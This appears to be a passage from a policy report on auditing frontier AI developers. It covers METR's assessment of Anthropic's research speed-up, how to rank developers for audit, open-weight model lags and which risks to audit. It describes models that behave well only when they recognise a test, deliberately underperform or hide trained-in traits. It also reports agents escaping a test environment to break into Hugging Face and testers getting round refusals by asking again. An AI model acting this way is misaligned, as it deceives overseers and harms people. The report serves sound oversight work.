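METR has examined Anthropic at several depths within a single year, so its work is the best available evidence on what a deeper audit adds. The most useful comparison concerns how much Anthropic's models speed up its own research. If each model helps to build the next, a company's capabilities could advance faster than its safety checks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

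In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on this risk. The reviewers relied largely on the report itself, though METR had also seen some of the internal evidence through other collaborations. They found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, and its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration. This criticism was serious and took fairly little work to produce, but showing that a company's argument is weak doesn't establish how fast the company is progressing.

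For that, METR needed access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over six auditor-months. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. At $30,000 a month for salary and overheads, which is only a guess, the labour would have cost about $190,000, less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit in the table. The cost is lower partly because METR was answering one question and did not test models itself. Still, a small oversight body seems able to afford a deep look at a single question.

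The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index combining the results of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Including the company's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument hard to sustain. In this case, a correct analysis of the company's public products would have misled readers about the company.

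Access to staff and records also let METR judge the causes of the current acceleration, which an outsider with only a list of benchmark scores could not have done. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Inside access did not make METR's estimate precise. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The team said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer can write an experiment in an hour and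 still wait days for the chips to run it.

#### How METR's account differed from the company's

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

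The numerical difference is tiny, but it matters because the company's threshold is at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing in the public sentence was clearly false, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had, and an auditor could not have known that without the private version.

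White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, later wrote in a letter to a committee of the British Parliament on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

#### What readers could not check

Most of the evidence behind those conclusions remains secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially.

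METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Readers therefore at least know where information is missing, but neither they nor Parliament can see what was removed. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, while accepting that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Auditing in depth therefore made METR more confident than it could make anyone else. An oversight body that commissions an audit can avoid this problem by securing, before the work begins, the right to read the full report. Otherwise it may pay for an AAL-2 audit and receive a conclusion it has to take on trust, which is the weakness of AAL-1.

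Anthropic also kept some control over what METR could examine. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The engagement is hard to place on the four-step scale because the team had interviews and records typical of AAL-2 but less direct use of models than AAL-1 provides. Auditors would do better to state a level for each finding than a single level for the whole engagement.

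METR has also found problems from inside another company. Its October 2026 review of OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### When a model recognises the test

Shallow audits can also miss bad behaviour because a language model, unlike an aircraft or a set of accounts, may behave better when it is being inspected. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy set of files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. A model that picks up on these clues may behave well in the test and badly with real users, and auditors who see only its answers will record good behaviour.

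An audit's result can be badly distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of real tasks, and auditors give it 1,000 test tasks. If it treats them all as real, the auditors should expect to see about ten harmful acts, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. If it recognises nine tests in ten and does nothing harmful in those, only 100 tests remain informative. The auditors should then expect to see one harmful act, and the chance of seeing none is 37 per cent.

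Running ten times as many tests would restore the original odds, and automated tests cost little to run. But extra tests add no information if the model recognises all of them as tests.

Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". This matters because of how Anthropic supports its conclusion that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect their behaviour across situations) that it has failed to notice. It relies on its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of training, and its alignment assessment, which looks for such aims directly.

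A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the alignment assessment most, because a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well when tested. It affects the evidence about training less, because that evidence does not depend on the model's behaviour under test. But Anthropic draws a weaker conclusion from the training evidence, judging such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the models and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment.

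Auditors need more than a model's answers if they want evidence that the model can't easily fake. Records of real use show how the model behaved when nothing indicated a test, at least if it had no information that anyone kept records. Training data shows what the developer rewarded. Auditors with access to the model's internal activity can also look for signs that it represents a conversation as artificial. AAL-1 includes almost none of this access, so an AAL-1 audit that finds no bad behaviour is better evidence about a model's skills than about its intentions. Even the evidence about skills can be wrong if the model deliberately underperforms.

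### The case against long audits

An audit can take so long that the models it covers are out of date by the time it ends. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and about halfway through, the company published the system card (the document describing a new model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's review of the August report covered models as they stood on 15 July but appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in 32. A developer more than about three months behind counts as a follower, so a developer that leads the field at the start of a long AAL-2 audit may be a follower by the end.

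Short audits go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 conclusions hold only briefly, and that changes to a system can make any audit misleading within days or weeks. The practical objection is that a finding about one model soon expires however much it cost, so spending heavily on it is wasteful.

Close access can also make auditors dependent on the company. Even honest auditors who spend three months in its office and hope to return the next year may soften their criticism without noticing. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to developers. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An auditor that depended on the developer's fees would have a further reason to hold back criticism.

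METR nevertheless published its disagreement with Anthropic, and the company had more formal power over one of METR's shallower reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. An auditor's dependence on a company seems to come less from the depth of the audit than from the company's freedom to refuse access next time. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not need to be invited back, though its staff might still want jobs at the company.

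The best-supported objection to deep audits is that shallower ones find many of the faults. The British institute needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's chatbot. METR's review in May exposed a badly supported argument with far less access than METR had for its later assessment. Even the main result of that later assessment only slightly changed the views of Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely. He noted that the Opus 5.5 system card had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Others had expected much less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. For a careful reader of public documents, METR's main contribution may have been to confirm from a more independent position what the company was already suggesting.

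*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on hidden behaviour, supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained 56 models, each with a concealed trait such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They planted each of 14 traits in four ways, which differed in how the model learned the trait and how strongly it had learned not to confess. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its trait. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and repeated the exercise 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

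With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. It succeeded most often, 52 to 58 per cent of the time, with tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the target. Tools for examining the target's internal activity helped much less. They raised average success from about 40 to 47 per cent on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the trait from example conversations. One tool, which altered internal activity to make the target more honest, cut success across all the models to 22.3 per cent.

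So the deepest access to the model was not the most useful, though a skilled human might get more from it than Haiku 4.5 did. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have replaced, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often neglected a tool or failed to tell signal from noise. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. A company may not offer this to ordinary customers, so auditors may have to negotiate even for this shallower access.

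The best tool missed the trait in about two cases in five, even with ten guesses, and its advantage largely vanished on models that had learned the trait from examples and received the stronger training against confession. Cheap tests are good at finding faults that nobody has hidden well, which probably includes most faults at most companies but perhaps not the most dangerous ones. Auditors also can't find out who is able to copy a model's weights by prompting the model.

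### Matching depth to the pace of change

These objections are much weaker against long examinations of a company's practices than against long examinations of individual models. How a company decides whether to release a model, protects its weights or responds to an incident may change little over several generations of models.

Suppose auditors spend six auditor-months learning how a company makes its release decisions, and the finding stays valid for a year. Each month of valid knowledge then takes half an auditor-month of work. If they spend the same effort on a model that the company replaces after two months, each month of valid knowledge takes three auditor-months, six times as much. That would be justified only if the model were a far greater source of danger than the release process, which also governs every later model.

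Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would prompt shorter reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as a system's settings. The lead auditor would combine the results. The monitoring tools this proposal assumes are still unfinished, but an oversight body can do deep annual audits and quick release checks without them.

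A deep audit also helps auditors decide how long later quick checks should be. During the deep audit, they can rerun some of the company's own tests and learn whether it reports the results honestly. If it does, they can rely on more of its results at the next release and finish the quick check in a week or two. They would confirm that the released model is the one the company tested, repeat a few of the most important tests, and spend some days attacking the safeguards. If the deep audit shows that the company picks favourable results, the quick check must take longer because the auditors have to produce their own evidence.

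Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, its good behaviour in a quick test is weak evidence about its aims. Auditors should therefore also ask what the company changed in training since the last deep audit. The short check is probably enough for a new version trained with the same methods on somewhat more data. A new training method, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability, is a reason to look at the training records again before relying on any test of behaviour.

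A company's practices can change quickly. It can lose its head of security in an afternoon, or rewrite its release rules a week before a launch it doesn't want to delay. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If auditors have confirmed that the weights are secure in two data centres and the company then copies them to a third, the finding covers only the first two until someone inspects the third.

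## Ranking the developers

Once an oversight body knows how deep its audits should go, it has to decide which developer to audit first. Preventable harm is a better basis for this choice than size or fame. It is the expected harm from a developer that an audit could avert by finding a fault or inducing better practice. The largest company may already have fixed most of what an auditor could find, and a more dangerous one may be free to ignore what the auditor tells it, so auditing either might prevent little harm.

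Suppose one company's models are expected to cause $2 billion of damage over the next year, and an audit would avert 2 per cent of it. That audit is worth $40 million. A second company's models are expected to cause $500 million of damage, but an audit would avert 20 per cent of it, because outsiders have never tested the models and the company would fix much of what an auditor found. The second audit is worth more, at $100 million, even though the second company's models are expected to cause less damage.

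Nobody can estimate these sums accurately for real developers. Officials can still score the factors that determine them, then check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the scores.

### What to score

Expected harm depends most obviously on what a developer's systems can do. Officials should score the company's most capable system, whether or not it is on sale, and score dangerous skills separately from general ability. Expected harm also depends on how the systems are used, both outside the company and inside it. Internal use matters because an agent with permission to change its developer's own code can do damage even if the developer has no customers.

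Weak security adds to the danger by making the weights easier to steal. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it gets the worst possible security score, because anyone can download, run and alter the model. Officials also need to know how well the safeguards work, and spending a few days trying to break them gives better evidence than reading the company's policy.

The share of harm that an audit could avert is harder to judge. It depends on whether auditors can get access, whether the company acts on what they find, and whether the dangerous model is still unreleased. Poor safeguards can raise or lower this share, because a careless company has more to fix but may also ignore the auditor's report.

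The ranking also counts what auditors would learn for later audits, but it is safer to add a bonus for this after calculating the main score, because even a small one can change the order of developers.

### A worked ranking of four invented developers

Alder is a leading developer with popular products, a powerful internal model and good safeguards, and it welcomes auditors. Birch is nearly as capable but careless. Cedar is a foreign company that trails the leading developers and publishes its models' weights. Damson also trails them, but it is based in the oversight body's country, keeps its weights private and has had little outside testing. Officials score each company from 0 to 10 on four kinds of danger, with 10 the most dangerous, and guess the share of harm an audit could prevent.

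| Developer | Capability | Use | Weak security | Weak safeguards | Share an audit could avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Birch | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 30% |
| Cedar | 7 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 5% |
| Damson | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 30% |

A company's priority is the weighted average of its four danger scores, multiplied by the share. With equal weights, Alder's average is 6.5 and its share is 25 per cent, so its priority is 1.63. An official who worries most about powerful, widely used systems might put 50 per cent of the weight on capability, 30 on use, and 10 each on security and safeguards. One who worries most about carelessness might put 20 per cent on capability, 10 on use, 30 on security and 40 on safeguards.

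| Weights | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Damson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.63 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Mostly capability and use | 2.10 | 2.34 | 0.38 | 1.74 |
| Mostly security and safeguards | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.44 | 2.16 |

Birch ranks first and Cedar last whichever weights the officials choose, but the order of Alder and Damson depends on the weights. With equal weights, both have an average danger of 6.5, and Damson ranks higher only because of the guess that an audit would avert 30 per cent of the harm there and 25 per cent at Alder. If the true figure for Damson is 20 per cent, its priority falls to 1.30 and Alder ranks above it. A ten-point error in one guess can therefore matter as much as a large change in the weights, so officials should probably spend more time on that guess than on the weights.

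A bonus for learning can also reverse the order. Suppose Alder gets an extra 0.5 because it offers unusual access, while Damson gets 0.1. With equal weights, Alder now leads Damson by 2.13 to 2.05.

Averaging can rank a developer too high, and officials should allow for this. A company with a weak, little-used model and no protection might score 1, 1, 10 and 10, an average of 5.5, not far below Alder's. Averages make sense only for developers whose models have already shown some dangerous capability.

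### The case for auditing leading developers first

New dangers tend to appear first in the leading developers' models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which arrived in April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. The best open-weight model at hacking that summer, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only matched models from February or earlier. An auditor who wanted to study the new danger in April therefore had to go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

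Many products also depend on the leaders' models. If an update makes a popular model obey instructions hidden in web pages, every coding tool and customer-service system built on it gets the fault the same day, and one audit finding can lead to a fix for all of them. This argument applies to any developer whose models are widely used, whether or not it leads. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

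Auditors can apply lessons from leaders to followers, who reach similar capabilities some months later, when the tests are ready. They can also learn from followers first. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to develop methods on open models and then transfer them to closed ones. Auditors can easily use a follower's model to learn how to test for skills it already has. They need a leader to learn about skills that no open model has yet, or about how a company supervises thousands of its own agents.

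The most capable systems may also run only inside a leading company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to customers. Flare's *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The risk from unreleased models seems the best reason to audit leading companies first, because there is no easy substitute for an audit. Examining these models and the controls around them requires inside access, whereas anyone with a subscription can test a released model.

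### The case for auditing followers first

The leading developers may already be the most careful. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), mostly on public evidence up to 3 June. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grades partly reward openness and political positions, so they are only a rough guide to safety, but the differences between companies are large.

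| Developer | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The same three companies led a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute found that they were the only ones of seven to report substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. In December the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a growing divide between them and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth and took part in METR's risk assessment in May. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

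xAI has not shut out every tester, however. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which MeriTalk describes as building on those that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the government can test these companies' models before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. For xAI this is a real opening, but a signed agreement does not show that anyone has run a thorough test.

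The leading developers also attract most of the remaining scrutiny. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. A fourth examination of a company like OpenAI will probably find less than a first examination of another developer.

Voluntary audits also burden the companies that accept them. A developer that refused METR's assessment would have avoided the work and public criticism that Anthropic accepted. If officials always start with whoever agrees, they give every developer a reason to refuse. They can partly correct this by counting missing information against a developer. For example, a company that won't show how it protects its weights would get the same score as one that protects them badly, until it provides evidence of better protection.

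The least careful company may cause the worst accident even if it reaches each dangerous capability late. Suppose a leader gains a dangerous hacking skill on 1 January and a follower gains it seven months later. By the end of the year, the leader has had it for twelve months and the follower for five. The follower is still more likely to cause a disaster in that year if its monthly risk is more than 2.4 times the leader's. With a three-month lag, the threshold falls to 1.33 times. Differences in care that large are plausible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, the model refused none.

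This calculation favours followers too much, because it treats a skill as equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The British institute regards the lag as time for defenders to use the leaders' models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model without safeguards. By the time the follower catches up, the leader will also have newer skills that nobody has prepared for.

Auditors may still have much to find at a developer graded C+. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents this autumn. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a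 lasting replacement. Officials can expect fewer faults from a leader with a good record, but they should check that the record still holds.

### How far open-weight models trail

Many developers that trail the leaders publish their model weights. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives a rough idea of how soon a dangerous capability found in a leader's model will be available to anyone, without safeguards.

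Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on an index of general ability. For each open model, he looked up the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best internal systems is probably longer.

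Moonshot, at about three months, is on the border between leading developers and followers. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies but not Moonshot or Amazon, so an official who started from those grades would miss the makers of both models.

Open models are further behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, and the best open model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The British institute had measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both measurements.

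How far GLM-5.2 lags behind other models depends on the length of the task. On short hacking problems, the British institute found it about as good as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

Public tests can make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains part of the difference. Officials should prefer tests whose questions the developers have never seen.

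Officials can also use the lag to plan. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the British institute has built. If a closed model was the first to solve it, as is usual, and the lag in hacking stays the same, attackers could download a comparable model by the summer of 2027.

### How attackers use open models

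Attackers already use open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers took software written for authorised security testing and ran it on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

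Low cost and weak safeguards make these models attractive to attackers. In the British institute's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

The NCSC's account is weaker evidence for auditing open-weight developers than it first appears. The centre said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It did not report how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, presumably to closed ones. A leading developer could act against resale, and an auditor could check how well the developer detects accounts that pass access to criminals.

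The leaders' safeguards against hacking still keep some abilities from attackers, if only for a few months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) argues instead that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, since nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. If that were right, the leaders' safeguards would protect very little, and auditing them would be a poor use of time.

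### What an audit of an open-weight developer can change

Auditors don't need permission to test a model they can download. The British institute, CAISI and SaferAI all tested GLM-5.2, and both government bodies found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI found GLM-5.2's protections mixed. They let the model help write attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but the model seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models. An oversight body can get findings like these from a short evaluation and save its auditor-months for companies it cannot examine any other way.

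Such tests reveal little about how the company trained the model, how it decides what to release, or what it will release next. An audit could usefully examine all three, but it has to happen before the weights are public to change who can use them. After release, copies stay on private computers, where auditors can't recall them and users can strip out the safeguards.

Z.ai provided such an opportunity in August 2026. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. An auditor with access during the delay could have tested whether the safety work survived simple alterations to the model and, if it did not, advised Z.ai to keep the weights private.

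A British or American official could not force Z.ai to accept an auditor or follow the auditor's advice. Foreign developers may be outside the law's reach, which lowers the share of harm that an audit could avert. Persuasion may still work, since Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey when xAI and Mistral did not. A Chinese regulator could compel Z.ai but not OpenAI. Two competent regulators could therefore agree on how dangerous each developer is and still rank them differently.

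Testing an open model can prevent harm even if its developer ignores the results. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Firefox's makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner, whatever Z.ai does. This is a strong reason to evaluate followers' open models promptly, though not a reason to give those followers the deepest audits.

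### What would move a follower above a leader

A credible offer of access before release could move an open-weight follower from last to first on the list. With equal weighting, Cedar is the most dangerous of the four invented developers, averaging 8.25, but it ranks last because an audit would avert only 5 per cent of the harm. That share might rise to 30 per cent if Cedar let auditors examine its next model before publishing the model's weights, and agreed to wait if they found a serious fault. Its priority would then be 2.48, ahead of Birch. Any share above about 27 per cent would put Cedar first.

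A top-ranked developer can also move down because its last audit worked. Suppose auditors found Alder's main faults last year and the company fixed them, so that another audit would prevent only 10 per cent of the harm. Alder's priority would fall to 0.65 with equal weights, and Damson would rank above it under all three sets of weights. Alder would rise again if changes at the company made last year's findings out of date.

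The strongest reason to raise the score of a follower with private weights would be a test showing that its model has a dangerous skill months earlier than expected, especially if the safeguards fail in the same test. Its score would also rise if its weights were stolen, its security staff left or it appeared to rely heavily on an unreleased model. A low public grade is weaker evidence, because it does not measure how capable the company's models are. Mistral has the lowest grade of the nine, but officials would need to know how far its models trail before giving it a leader's place.

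Among real companies, xAI is a good candidate for a higher rank. It has a failing grade and a poor record with outside testers, but it is American and has already agreed to government testing. A first deep audit there would probably prevent more harm than another general audit of Anthropic, which METR has examined repeatedly this year. Because the grade is based on evidence from June, officials should first spend a week or two checking what xAI's best model can do and whether the company has hired the safety staff it lacked.

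## Choosing the risks to examine

Birch, the careless developer in the worked example, ranked first under every set of scoring weights, but officials still have to tell the auditors which risks to examine. The auditors could test whether Birch's model helps people make weapons, look for ways to steal the model's weights, or study how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Each job needs different specialists, and one audit can't do them all well. Most officials will start from an existing list of risks, and the main lists have different gaps.

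### What the lists include and leave out

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse of a model, from fraud to building a nuclear weapon. The second is unintended behaviour, such as permanently deleting important files, and they include loss of human control here. The third is information security, which covers theft of weights, research secrets and customer data, as well as sabotage of the models. The fourth is social harms that arise from ordinary use, including addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

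They checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. Every entry fitted a category, except those that involved another kind of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little damage, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. The check is good evidence that the list covers harms that have already happened, but weak evidence that it covers dangers that have not yet appeared. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis.

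The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as personalised deception of a large population. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A teenager can become dependent on a fairly simple chatbot, so a developer could plausibly leave dependence out of its assessment.

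American state laws are narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as focused more on catastrophe than on immediate risks such as bias, misinformation or loss of privacy. Davis Wright Tremaine calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to California's and New York's.

Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the policies of the large developers, the laws of California and New York, and the EU code.

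| Kind of risk | Company policies | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Social harms | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

This table is too coarse to show some gaps in the legal texts. The state definitions require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up one person at a time. If 60 users killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged each of them in a separate conversation, their deaths would probably not count.

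The definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore exclude a criminal who closely directs a model while it breaks into hospitals, however much damage they do. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. Illinois has the same two exclusions.

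The reporting rules have a gap even for information security, which the table marks as covered. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that discovers its weights were stolen must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer would not have to report the theft if the thief had copied the model but not yet used it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill Representative Didech introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would require developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children as well as the public. The audit requirement that Illinois enacted does not cover child protection.

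An official who is free to choose which risks to audit should start with all four of Brundage and colleagues' categories, since it is easier to remove a risk from the list than to notice that one is missing. The laws are still useful for identifying which findings a regulator could take enforcement action on.

### Narrowing the list

Preventable harm is the right measure for choosing risks as well as developers. To estimate it, an official can multiply the expected harm from a risk by the chance that an audit would find a serious fault, the chance that the developer would then fix it, and the chance that nobody else would have dealt with it. The official then has to check that a suitable auditor is free.

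Expected harm combines severity and likelihood. The EU code treats a risk as more serious if the harm can spread faster than defences, set off other harms or be very hard to reverse, or if a few people can do enormous damage. An engineered virus has all of these features. A leak of customer data can also be serious, but the company can warn its customers and reset their passwords. Developers that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each risk they identify. Auditors can start from these estimates, but the developers have an interest in keeping them low.

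Auditors' chance of finding a fault depends on the access they will have. They can usually find out whether a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, but they are much less likely to find out whether a model would betray its users in a situation nobody has thought to test.

The developer also has to be able to fix what the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues limit their list to risks traceable to something a company did or failed to do, which is a good reason to leave out the loss of skills across society. No single developer could reverse that loss, even if it accepted all the audit's findings.

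Some fixes also don't last. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on an attempt to make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to useful abilities, but further training could undo its effect. An auditor who recommended filtering for a model with public weights might prevent less harm than the first test results suggested.

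Other people may already be checking for some risks. Customers notice when a coding agent deletes their files, and they can switch to another developer. Privacy regulators investigate leaks of personal data, and courts hear claims from people who were harmed. But officials should ask to see the results of these checks before relying on them. For example, an information security certificate may not cover attacks specific to AI, such as secretly corrupting a model's training data.

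Finally, auditors need expertise in the risk they are examining. The EU code suggests that someone is qualified to evaluate a model for a particular risk if they have a relevant doctorate, have designed a widely used test, or have three years of directly relevant work experience. A capable generalist cannot gain this expertise during an audit. If nobody suitable is free, the official should drop the risk from this audit and find someone else to examine it, since a superficial check could reassure people without good reason.

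### The pull towards easy measurements

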